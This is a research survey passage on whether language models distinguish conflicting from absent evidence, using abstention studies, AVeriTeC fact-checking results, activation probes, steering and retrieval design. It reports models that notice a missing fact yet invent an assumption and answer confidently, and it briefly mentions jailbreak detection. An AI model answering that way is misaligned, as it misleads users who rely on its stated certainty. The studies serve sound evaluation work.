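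Gu and colleagues read the intermediate reasoning of two open models on questions that lacked a necessary fact, and found that the models often answered even after noticing the gap. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 recognized the problem in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognized it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. When the models noticed the gap but didn't abstain, they made up an assumption and gave a definite answer.

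Gu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. Abstention rose to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model and 72.4% for the Qwen model, and both abstained in over 99% of cases where they had noticed the gap. Accuracy on sound questions fell by about four or five percentage points. Like the tax check, the training makes the model judge the evidence separately from solving the problem. Both methods work, which suggests that much of the failure comes from the models' tendency to try to solve whatever problem they are given, and less from an inability to see the defect.

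The same tendency can affect answers to the pharmacist's question. "Can my patient take A with B?" calls for a decision, and a model can reach one from the trial alone. Separately asking the model to list any documents that disagree would probably reveal the case reports, but would require a second call.

### When silence justifies a "no"

A model can also mistake absent evidence for a denial. As with the register of drug interactions, an omission justifies a "no" only if the record is complete. A model that misjudges whether the record is complete either turns N into a firm answer or fails to use a record that answers the question.

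Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested this with 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in a pair share a question and a set of facts, none of which mentions the item asked about. One question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The correct answer is "no" if the titles come from the official index of the whole conference. It is "unknown" if they come from the top 20 results of a keyword search or from a complete index of only the main track.

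The table compares a plain prompt with one that explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and prompt | Said "no" when the evidence was insufficient | Said "unknown" when the evidence justified "no" | Both members of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
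| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, plain | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |

With the plain prompt, all three models gave unjustified "no" answers more often than unnecessary "unknown" answers. Explaining the rule helped, but other additions mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. When Qwen had to review its own answer, for example, its unjustified "no" answers fell to 8.8%, but its unnecessary "unknown" answers rose to 42.3%.

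Min and colleagues also used real drug labels, showing a model either the full warnings and precautions section or a single numbered subsection, and asking about a phrase that appeared in neither. With the plain prompt, Gemma treated the subsection as complete in about 90% of cases, and Claude Haiku in about 59%. Qwen never made that mistake, but it answered "unknown" for three-quarters of the full sections. Given the rule and time to reason, all three recognized every subsection as too narrow and accepted at least 94.8% of the full sections.

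The models still had difficulty with incomplete lists, even when given the rule and time to reason. The researchers removed some titles from real conference proceedings, and Claude Haiku correctly answered "unknown" in 27.8% of these cases and Gemma in 3.4%. Both correctly answered "unknown" in over 90% of cases when the list was complete but covered only one of the two collections in the question. Models seem to detect more easily that a source covers a narrower subject than that it is only a sample.

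These are small models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has a newer replacement, so larger or newer models may do better. When the models had to describe what their evidence covered before deciding, their mistakes most often started in that description. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they got both members right in 95% to 100% of the pairs whose text stated whether a list was complete or partial, but in only 6% to 15% of pairs where the type of source was the only clue. This suggests that, whatever the model's size, a developer who loads an interaction list into the pharmacist's software should add a sentence saying which drugs the list covers and whether it is complete.

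## How well do automated fact-checkers use the two undecided verdicts?

The best-known fact-checking benchmark, *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), offers a larger test of both kinds of doubt because it has one verdict for conflicting evidence and another for too little evidence. It contains 4,568 real claims investigated by 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, one annotator wrote questions, answered them from web pages that predated the claim, and chose a verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the claim, questions and answers, also chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers dropped the claim if the verdicts still differed.

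| Verdict | Share of the 1,000 test claims | Closest evidence state |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 25.5% | T |
| Refuted | 62.0% | F |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 6.3% | B |
| Not enough evidence | 6.2% | N |

The two undecided verdicts correspond only loosely to contradictory and absent evidence. "Not enough evidence" covers claims with no relevant evidence, but also claims with some that is inconclusive. The conflicting verdict also covers cherry-picking, in which a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context.

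*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." Emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to about 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. These figures don't contradict each other, so the evidence state of the literal claim is T, but the claim is misleading because the speaker left out the 2018 rise. Likewise, an advertisement stating that a trial found drug A safe with drug B would be true, but cherry-picked if it ignored the case reports.

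### The early record

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues report in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) that the benchmark's original baseline system almost never predicted the conflicting verdict correctly, even when given the annotators' evidence. They add that no system scored above 0.1 on either undecided verdict in the second shared task, a public competition held in 2025. Its test set had only about 17 conflicting claims and 42 with not enough evidence. If the score is the share of claims a system got right, no system got more than one conflicting claim and four not-enough-evidence claims right.

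The competition's main score counts a correct verdict only if the system also retrieved evidence similar to the annotators'. If the scores for each verdict follow this rule, poor retrieval explains part of the failure. The rule also works poorly for absent evidence, because a system that correctly reports finding nothing useful gets no credit unless it found roughly the same inconclusive material as the annotators.

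The winning score in the second competition was 33.17%, compared with 63% in the first, which Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. The second competition required small open models and measured evidence differently, so the lower score doesn't mean that systems got worse.

Overall accuracy can hide these failures. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists two leading systems with 75.2% and 72.4% accuracy on the benchmark's 500 development claims. A system that never used either undecided verdict could still reach 85.4% on that set.

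### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave language models the annotators' evidence, so the models did not have to retrieve any. The sample had 150 claims with conflicting evidence, 35 with not enough evidence, and 100 with one-sided evidence (50 supported and 50 refuted). The prompt strongly favoured the conflicting verdict. It listed four situations that call for that verdict, told the models not to label such cases as refuted, and gave three examples that all ended in "conflicting".

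| Judge | Conflicting claims: right verdict | Conflicting claims: chose a side | Not-enough claims: chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.3% | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.3% | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 72.0% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Three older models, by majority | 77.3% | 18.7% | 17.1% |

These judges rarely mistook conflicting evidence for missing evidence, answering "not enough" for between 4% and 15% of the claims with conflicting evidence. They more often made the error of calling such claims supported or refuted, and the models in the tax test made the same error in their calculations.

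Judges choose a side when there is too little evidence as well as when the evidence conflicts. Xu also tested the four newer judges on VitaminC-Mixed, a set that combines contradictory sentences from Wikipedia pages before and after an edit. They chose a side on 24% to 38% of the conflicting claims and 38% to 48% of the claims without enough evidence. Some of the apparent conflicts are probably updates, which a judge should resolve in favour of the newer sentence.

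To find out whether the judges had noticed the conflicts, Xu asked each one about the AVeriTeC evidence again in a fresh conversation. The new prompt asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, required a quotation for each, and didn't mention verdicts. Two judges passed the validity checks Xu had set in advance. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had earlier chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Among claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they reported two-sided evidence for only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively.

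All four judges also answered this question sensibly for the not-enough claims, reporting two sides for at most 14% of them. Models can therefore often tell the evidence states apart when asked directly, yet still give a verdict that ignores the difference. The second question may have prompted an analysis that the judges didn't perform when choosing a verdict, so it doesn't prove that they knowingly ignored a conflict.

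The wording of the main prompt made a large difference. When Xu gave only the four verdicts with a short definition of each, the judges chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The detailed prompt produced more false reports of conflict according to the study's figures, although Xu concludes that it produced fewer. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it prevented 51 wrong choices among the 150 conflicting claims and added 9 false reports of conflict among the 100 one-sided ones.

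### What it costs to report more conflicts

Xu tried several remedies on the three older models, most of which reduced wrong choices at the expense of correct verdicts elsewhere.

| Method | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Right verdict on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no conflicting verdict available | 88.7% | 95% |
| Majority vote, all four verdicts available | 18.7% | 78% |
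| One vote for "conflicting" is enough | 10.0% | 67% |
| Choose a side only if average confidence is at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Another model checks each part of the claim for conflict | 10.0% | 65% |
| That check plus a confidence of at least 0.85 | 8.7% | 64% |

The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they should have chosen a side. It averaged 0.933 when they were right to do so and 0.902 when they were wrong. For example, they rejected the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" with a confidence of 0.96. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

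Xu also had the newer judges list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. This reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's wrong choices from 29.3% to 18.0%, but its false reports of conflict rose from 9% to 20%. The method helped gpt-oss-120b without increasing its false reports, but did not help Mistral Small 4. In 18 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 27 remaining wrong choices, its own list included evidence against the side it chose.

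These losses matter more in the full benchmark, where conflicting claims are rare. Of 1,000 claims in the test set's proportions, 63 would be conflicting and 875 one-sided. At the older models' rates, adding the conflicting verdict would gain about 49 correct answers on conflicting claims and lose about 149 on one-sided claims. The estimate is rough because Xu's one-sided claims were evenly split between supported and refuted, but it shows why a developer who optimises overall accuracy might build a system that almost never reports a conflict.

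Scoring by accuracy also rewards guessing. Refuted claims outnumber conflicting ones by about 42 to 1 in the 2025 test set, so "conflicting" is the better guess only when the evidence is more than about 42 times as likely for a conflicting claim as for a refuted one. Xu cites a related explanation by Adam Kalai and colleagues, that training and evaluation reward confident guesses over admissions of uncertainty, but doesn't test it. The rarity of conflicting claims in the benchmark cannot by itself explain errors by models that Xu did not train on the benchmark.

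### More roles and larger models

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether more computation helps. They gave open models 300 AVeriTeC claims, including 45 for each undecided verdict, and mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. They compared single judges, a vote of five readings by one model, and a "Tribunal". In the Tribunal, two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and a third judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which side proposed it. A program then derives the verdict.

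| System | Right on conflicting claims (of 45) | Right on not-enough claims (of 45) | All "not enough" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 7 | 33 | 93 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 1 | 38 | 151 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 1 | 36 | 139 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion | 0 | 42 | 218 |
| Five readings by the 9-billion Qwen model | 6 | 33 | 88 |
| Six versions of the Tribunal | 0 | 33–35 | 131–148 (abstentions) |

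The systems appear to recognise missing evidence well, but they also used "not enough" for many other claims. The larger Qwen model was right in only 38 of the 151 cases (25%) where it gave that verdict. It often reported conflicting evidence as missing evidence. At least 22 of the 151 claims had conflicting evidence, because the other three groups can account for no more than 129.

Pavlíček and colleagues' instructions probably explain much of the difference between their results and Xu's. They reserved the conflicting verdict for passages that support and contradict the same assertion, with nothing to resolve the disagreement. They didn't mention cherry-picking, and they told the judge to mark a claim as refuted if any part of it was false. Belnap's table for "and" also gives F when one half is T and the other F, but under Xu's prompt, such a claim counts as conflicting. A model that followed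 the stricter instructions perfectly would therefore disagree with many of AVeriTeC's labels.

The Tribunal added another obstacle because its program reports a conflict only if the third model accepts quotations on both sides. This happened in just 2 of the 958 verdicts the Tribunals reached. Otherwise the Tribunal either chose a side or abstained, and the researchers counted each abstention as "not enough".

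Pavlíček and colleagues also removed all the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The smaller Qwen model still labelled 14% of claims as supported or refuted, and the larger one 7%. One Tribunal rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals because a passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365. Some of these verdicts had a basis, since some passages did bear on the claim and a model may also know the answer from training.

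### Where the wrong verdict enters the system

A program that checks the model's answer can also cause a wrong "not enough information" verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced 293 claims through a system in which such a program changed any verdict that failed its validation rules to "not enough information". Of these claims, 100 came from AVeriTeC and the rest from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two sets of claims based on Wikipedia.

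With the annotators' evidence available, the system's standard version correctly labeled six of the seven AVeriTeC claims that had not enough evidence, but none of the six that had conflicting evidence. There are too few claims in each group to give reliable rates. But the system answered "not enough" for 30 AVeriTeC claims, including 19 that the evidence refuted.

Across the three datasets, the researchers examined 33 such errors on claims that had a definite answer and all the necessary evidence. The model itself had abstained in 15 cases, and the validation rules had replaced its verdict in the other 18. One rule required an extra check whenever a claim contained a reporting verb. It treated the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb, and the check blocked the verdict. Another rule requires a verdict of conflicting evidence if the model marks passages as pointing in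 opposite directions. If the model chooses a side anyway, the program returns "not enough information", even though the model has recorded evidence on both sides.

Related material also made absent evidence harder to recognise. The Wikipedia-based sets included 65 claims labelled as lacking enough information. When the system searched a small collection of passages, it got only one wrong among the 39 claims whose subject the collection didn't cover, but 15 wrong among the 26 for which the collection covered a related claim. When it searched all of Wikipedia instead, its correct answers fell from 49 to 14 of the 65, and in nearly all the errors it judged the claim either supported or refuted. Evidence the annotators missed may have justified some of those verdicts.

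### Are the labels reliable enough?

Some of these errors could come from mistakes in the labels. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos had new annotators repeat the work for 100 claims and measured a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.619. If chance agreement assumes four equally likely verdicts, the annotators agreed on about 71 claims.

Xu points out that agreement was reported only overall, not for each verdict. The overall figure could hide complete disagreement about which claims have conflicting evidence. If the original and new annotators each labelled seven claims conflicting, with no overlap, that would account for only 14 of the 29 disagreements. A sample of 100 would also contain too few conflicting claims to measure agreement on them well.

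Xu's own attempt to check the labels gives more reason for concern. Two reviewers applied the same written rules to 20 claims and agreed on 10. One thought three claims should keep a conflicting verdict, and the other thought two different claims should. Xu did not complete the full review and reports no human-confirmed error rate.

The models' shared errors may also point to a problem with the labels or instructions. In the study of roles and model size, the larger Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The models may share a bias, or the researchers' stricter instructions may have led both away from the benchmark's labels.

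But bad labels are unlikely to explain all of the errors. Xu's detailed prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's wrong choices on conflicting claims by 34 percentage points and raised its false reports of conflict on one-sided claims by only 9 points, so the labels must reflect a real difference in the evidence. The two judges that passed Xu's checks also found both supporting and refuting evidence for about two-thirds of the conflicting claims they got wrong. The remaining third may include label errors, misread evidence, and cherry-picked claims with no refuting evidence to find.

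Some disagreements may not be errors. *AmbiFC*, a dataset of 10,000 claims, was built around evidence that permits conflicting but valid interpretations. In Xu's review, one person also read the 20 claims without their evidence and judged that nine did not specify clearly what would make them true. Four gave no time period, and four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard. Two careful annotators could understand such a claim differently and so choose different verdicts from the same evidence.

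## Do a model's internal activations separate conflict from ignorance?

In Xu's experiment, judges often chose one side and then, when asked about the evidence in a new prompt, quoted material on both. Some of the information missing from their verdicts may be present in a model's activations, the lists of up to several thousand numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. If the lists for the trial and the case reports differ consistently from those for the leaflets, software could warn the pharmacist of a conflict even when the model answers "safe".

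### How a probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 inputs with conflicting documents and 1,000 with consistent ones. She runs them through the model without changing its parameters, and records the activations h at one layer, usually for the last token. The probe then computes

p(conflict) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

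where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations and b is a constant. She fits w and b on part of the data and tests the probe on the rest. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the model the information becomes available.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random conflicting input above a random consistent one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The share of warnings that are right also depends on the threshold for a warning and on how common conflicts are, so an AUC of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of warnings would be right.

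The probe may also have learned features of the question's text, such as its length or a keyword, rather than conflict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing each probe with a classifier that uses only such features, and attributes only the difference in performance to the model's internal state. According to the paper, probing studies usually omit this control.

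Even a genuine signal in the activations may have no effect on the answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The activations contained information about both options, which often differed. To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change it. In *steering*, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction (often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input) and α sets the strength. If the answers change as predicted, the activations along v affect the model's behaviour.

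### ContextConflict

In September 2026, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* introduced ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 samples covering six kinds of disagreement between supplied documents.

| Type | Samples | How the documents differ |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1,004 | Some evidence is false |
| Inferential | 787 | Lines of reasoning reach different conclusions |
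| Temporal | 960 | Claims were true at different times |
| Granularity | 1,020 | Compatible answers differ in detail |
| Perspective | 1,010 | Sources take opposing positions |
| Ambiguity | 1,000 | One name refers to several people or things |

Only the first three types have a single expected answer, so the study reports accuracy for those alone.

| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
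|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.7% | 51.8% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 27.5% | 19.5% |

The researchers then trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell each conflicting sample from a consistent version of it. For most types of conflict, the AUC passed 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable earliest, while inferential conflicts and misinformation became detectable later. The results for gpt-oss-20b were similar.

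The probes did well on debates in which one sentence affirmed a claim and another denied it, but performed near chance on subtler conflicts between news articles that differed only in emphasis and choice of facts. Case reports that describe bleeding without mentioning the trial may be more like the news articles.

The researchers made the consistent versions by removing the evidence that caused the conflict, so these versions are usually shorter and contain fewer documents. This is a weakness in the design, because a probe could score well partly by detecting length. The near-chance result for news articles is some evidence against this, since removing the opposing articles must have shortened those inputs too. A classifier based on length alone would show whether length could explain the probe's scores.

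Some consistent versions may also lack evidence. One sample asks whether the conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. The conflict apparently comes from two added statements, that people who write music manuals are often enthusiasts and that a scholar of chant may have other motives. Without them, the documents establish only that he was a musician who wrote such a book, and that some musicians love music. That leaves the question open, so for this sample the probe would be comparing a mild conflict with absent evidence labeled "consistent".

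### The pull towards the first source

The same study measured how the order of documents affects the activations. The researchers gave the model each document separately, averaged the resulting activations, and compared the average with the activations for all the documents together. At every layer, the activations for the documents together leaned towards those for the first document.

The summaries showed the same bias toward the first document. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized documents about ambiguous names, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the measured influence, compared with about 34% for an equal share. It accounted for 38.4% in granularity conflicts, about twice an equal share, and 35.0% in perspective conflicts, about one and a half times an equal share. After the documents were shuffled, whichever came first still had the most influence.

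To counter this, the researchers steered the model from the combined activations towards the average of the separate ones. They computed the steering direction from 20% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% → 37.0% | 27.5% → 35.4% | 19.5% → 38.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.7% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 56.0% | 63.2% → 64.1% |

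Llama's summaries also drew more evenly on their sources. But the steering direction represents the pull of the first document, and the researchers did not steer along the directions their probes had found. The gains are therefore evidence that document order affects the answers, but they do not show whether the model uses the conflict signal.

### Other conflict probes

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, trained a four-class probe on models that read both images and text. Three classes are conflicts between two sources (image and text, image and memory, or text and memory), and the fourth is "no conflict". The probe classifies each token as the model reasons, with an AUC between 0.932 and 0.988.

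Despite these scores, the probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and raised false alarms on 11.3% of the others. Conflict tokens made up about 4% to 7% of the text, so at those rates only 17% to 28% of the flagged tokens would be real conflicts. Combining the flags over a whole response identified the type of conflict much more reliably. A language model produced the training labels by annotating the written reasoning, so a classifier that reads only the text might do nearly as well. The "no conflict" label covers agreement and silence, and the design has no separate class for absent evidence.

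*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds a probe to a RAG system. The system splits the retrieved passages into single statements, keeps the most relevant ones and runs each through the model separately. The probe, a small neural network, labels each statement as consistent or in conflict with the model's parametric knowledge. The system then marks the conflicting statements so that the model, which has had extra training, attends to them. The probe was 97% to 98% accurate on the kind of edited facts it was trained on, and 80% to 89% accurate on three other benchmarks. On one of these, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.4 with the probe, 61.7 without it and 60.3 with a random probe.

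This probe would not warn the pharmacist that the trial and the case reports conflict, because it never compares one document with another. If the model learned nothing about drugs A and B in training, neither label fits, but the probe still outputs one of them.

A probe for one kind of conflict may also fail on another. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) tested whether probes transfer between general questions and computer code, where a model may remember an outdated function. It concluded that a general concept of conflict is "not strongly linearly embedded" in the models, although larger models showed more evidence of one.

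### A direction that carries across tasks

Steering along a single direction has transferred more widely. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations for a plain question, such as "What is the capital of France?", with its activations when the same question followed a false passage naming Lyon. Adding the difference made the model rely more on its memory, and subtracting it made the model rely more on the passage. A direction computed from one dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B's use of memory from 15.8% to 83.9% on another dataset, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on a third. Steering also improved the use of retrieved documents, conversation histories and written rules.

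The direction controls which source the model follows, but it is a poor detector of conflict. When Lou and colleagues replaced the false passages with correct or irrelevant ones, they got similar directions, with cosines of 0.875 to 0.899 (1 means identical). Across four datasets, the direction from irrelevant passages produced between 48% and 82% of the original direction's shift towards memory. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the presence of any passage, even an irrelevant one.

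The difference between the two directions is more relevant to the pharmacist. If they have equal length and a cosine of about 0.9, their difference is nearly half as long as either. Subtracting the irrelevant-passage direction from the conflict direction would remove the plain question from the comparison, leaving only the contrast between conflicting and silent passages. A probe or steering test on that difference would give direct evidence on whether the model separates conflicting passages from silent ones.

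### When steering only changes the label

A successful steering result can also be misleading. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied Llama 3.2 1B, which never used the label "contradiction" on their test. For example, given that Alice is married to Bob, it accepted that Alice is married to Alice. Steering appeared to fix this completely when they applied it only to problems with contradictions. But it had only made the word "contradiction" more likely, so when they applied it to problems the model already solved, the model reported contradictions that weren't there and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%.

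The test also treats some cases of absent evidence as contradictions. Given "A is next to B" and "B is next to C", the model must label "A is next to C" a contradiction. But three people at a round table all sit next to each other, so the premises neither prove nor rule out the claim, and its evidence state is N. Such items make up 2,088 of the 4,957 labeled contradictions in the main test.

### Signs of ignorance

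Research on how models represent missing knowledge has mostly developed separately from research on how they represent conflict. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. The model that Lindsey's team studied refused to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names switched the refusal off. (A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something in the input.) When these features activated wrongly, the model made up an answer. The team could cause both refusals and false answers by intervening in the model.

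A model can be familiar with a name without having evidence about a claim that involves it. It may have read thousands of pages about drug A and thousands about drug B, but none about the combination. Both names would be familiar, so on this account the default refusal might switch off when the pharmacist needs it.

Itai and colleagues compared three reasons for abstaining: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, and a harmful request. For each reason, they used 64 pairs of questions, each pair built from one template. In one missing-knowledge pair, the first question asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the second asked who wrote an invented novel. They took the difference in average activations between the two halves of the pairs as the abstention direction for that reason.

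Adding these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B generally made it abstain more, and subtracting them made it abstain less. Directions computed from unmatched questions had weaker effects, which supports careful matching in future tests. The three directions overlapped only slightly:

| Pair of reasons | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous question and missing knowledge | 0.163 |
| Missing knowledge and harmful request | 0.190 |
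| Ambiguous question and harmful request | 0.092 |

Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real. The overlap also affects behaviour. When the researchers subtracted the harmful-request direction, the model named an actress for a nonexistent film character it had previously failed to recall.

These results suggest that a model's activations contain a tendency to abstain that is shared across different reasons for abstaining, along with information about the particular reason. But the study did not test conflicting evidence. Adding that condition would show whether conflict has its own direction in the activations or mainly shares the one for missing knowledge.

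### Computing both from one set of activations

One method produces separate scores for conflict and ignorance. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first applied Dempster-Shafer theory to the activations of models that answer questions about images, but measured only conflict. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) added a score for ignorance.

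The method uses the last activations before the model scores each possible next token. It treats every activation as a piece of evidence for or against each token. If the supporting weights for a token add up to e⁺ and the opposing weights to e⁻, the mass for it is 1 − exp(−e⁺) and the mass against it is 1 − exp(−e⁻). The conflict score is the conflict mass K between all the support and all the opposition. The ignorance score is the sum of exp(−e⁻) over all tokens. The table shows what one token adds to each score if the other tokens have no evidence either way.

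| Weights for one token | Added to conflict | Added to ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +2, −3 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1, +2, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show a flaw in the ignorance score. The score depends only on opposing evidence, so a token with strong support and no opposition adds as much to it as a token with no evidence.

Huang and colleagues tested how well each score ranked wrong or harmful responses above acceptable ones for four models. These are the average AUCs:

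| Kind of failure | Conflict score | Ignorance score |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations about objects or relations in an image | 0.761 | 0.657 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to elicit harmful content) | 0.757 | 0.665 |
| Images altered to fool the model | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Images unlike the training data | 0.894 | 0.948 |

The paper concludes that hallucinations come mainly from internal conflict, and that failures on unfamiliar images come mainly from missing information. The results for individual models only partly support this. For InternVL2.5, the ignorance score detected hallucinations better than the conflict score did (0.768 to 0.611). On unfamiliar images, the two scores performed almost equally well for two of the four models, and most of the average difference came from DeepSeek-VL2. The test data also had no labels for the causes of errors, so these results can't show whether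 the scores identify causes as well as detect errors.

The larger problem for the pharmacist is that the "evidence" here is a single list of numbers, which the model computes after it has read everything. Some of them will count for a token and others against it whether the input contains the trial, the case reports, both or neither. Nothing links a positive weight to the trial or a negative one to the case reports. The numbers also come from the same computation, so they are hardly the distinct bodies of evidence that Dempster's rule requires. The scores may be useful warnings of error, but a high conflict score is no reason to look for two documents that disagree.

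### The test that would answer the question

A direct test would train one probe on all four evidence states, using inputs that match in length and wording. The inputs for absent evidence need the most care. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that the way researchers construct these cases determines what they can conclude a fact-checking system has learned from them. If they just delete the documents, a probe can identify the cases by detecting that text is missing. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) found that a classifier could often pick out the sufficient set of passages without seeing the question, scoring 0.743 in one comparison.

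That study built some of its pairs by keeping the passages fixed and changing the question, which would work well here. Invented drugs would prevent the model from relying on memory. Each input could contain two short reports, one from a trial and one from a hospital:

| Evidence state | Trial | Hospital | Question asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | no extra bleeding | no extra bleeding | absence of bleeding |
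| F | extra bleeding | extra bleeding | absence of bleeding |
| B | one finding | the opposite finding | absence of bleeding |
| N | any of the above | any of the above | absence of drowsiness |

The documents for B and N can then be identical, so the probe can't separate the two states by length, number of documents or general signs of disagreement. The question should be about bleeding in half the inputs and drowsiness in the other half, with the reports changed to match, so that neither word predicts the state. The researchers should test the probe on topics and phrasings that weren't in its training data, and compare it with a classifier that uses only the text's surface features.

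The arrangement of the four states would be as informative as the probe's accuracy. If the model represents only how likely a claim is, conflicting and absent evidence should both fall in the middle of a line from false to true, as both gave the pharmacist a probability of 0.5. If the model represents support and opposition separately, as Belnap's two marks do, conflicting and absent evidence should fall at opposite corners of a square.

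The intervention would steer the model along the difference between B and N. When the input contains conflicting reports, steering towards N should change the model's explanation from "the sources disagree" to "the sources don't cover this". When the reports don't address the question, steering towards B should do the reverse. Answers to the T and F cases should stay the same. Following Yuan and Vlachos, the researchers should also check that steering does more than make certain words more likely, for example by asking for the explanation in several forms.

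No published study appears to include this whole test, but existing studies contain most of its parts. Lou and colleagues used conflicting and irrelevant passages, and Itai and colleagues used matched pairs and an intervention. If the probe succeeded and the intervention failed, the model would represent the distinction without using it, much as the tax models could label a contradiction but calculated an answer anyway. If the probe failed, the information might still be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect, so the next step would be to try larger models and more flexible probes.

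## How can retrieval systems and agent memories keep the two apart?

Software can tell contradictory evidence from absent evidence without reading a model's activations, by recording what each passage supports before the model writes an answer and passing that record on to the user. Ordinary retrieval systems keep no such record and lose the distinction at several points between the search and the answer.

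### Where an ordinary pipeline loses the distinction

Many search components turn the question and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and fetch the passages closest to the question. Closeness mainly reflects topic. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each of 5,000 facts. In a small public model's embeddings, the three kinds overlapped in one cluster, and a larger model only began to separate them. The trial and the case reports would both rank high for the pharmacist's question, but so would the leaflets on each drug alone. She would therefore get a full list of relevant-looking passages whether the evidence was contradictory or absent.

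Some systems then discard passages that disagree. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two such systems with a standard one on questions with conflicting evidence. The standard system used every passage and got 49.2% right. A system that used only the top-ranked passage got 52.3%, and one that kept only a mutually consistent set got 57.8%. Developers who measure only correct answers therefore have a reason to discard conflicting passages. If they discard the case reports, no later step can recover them.

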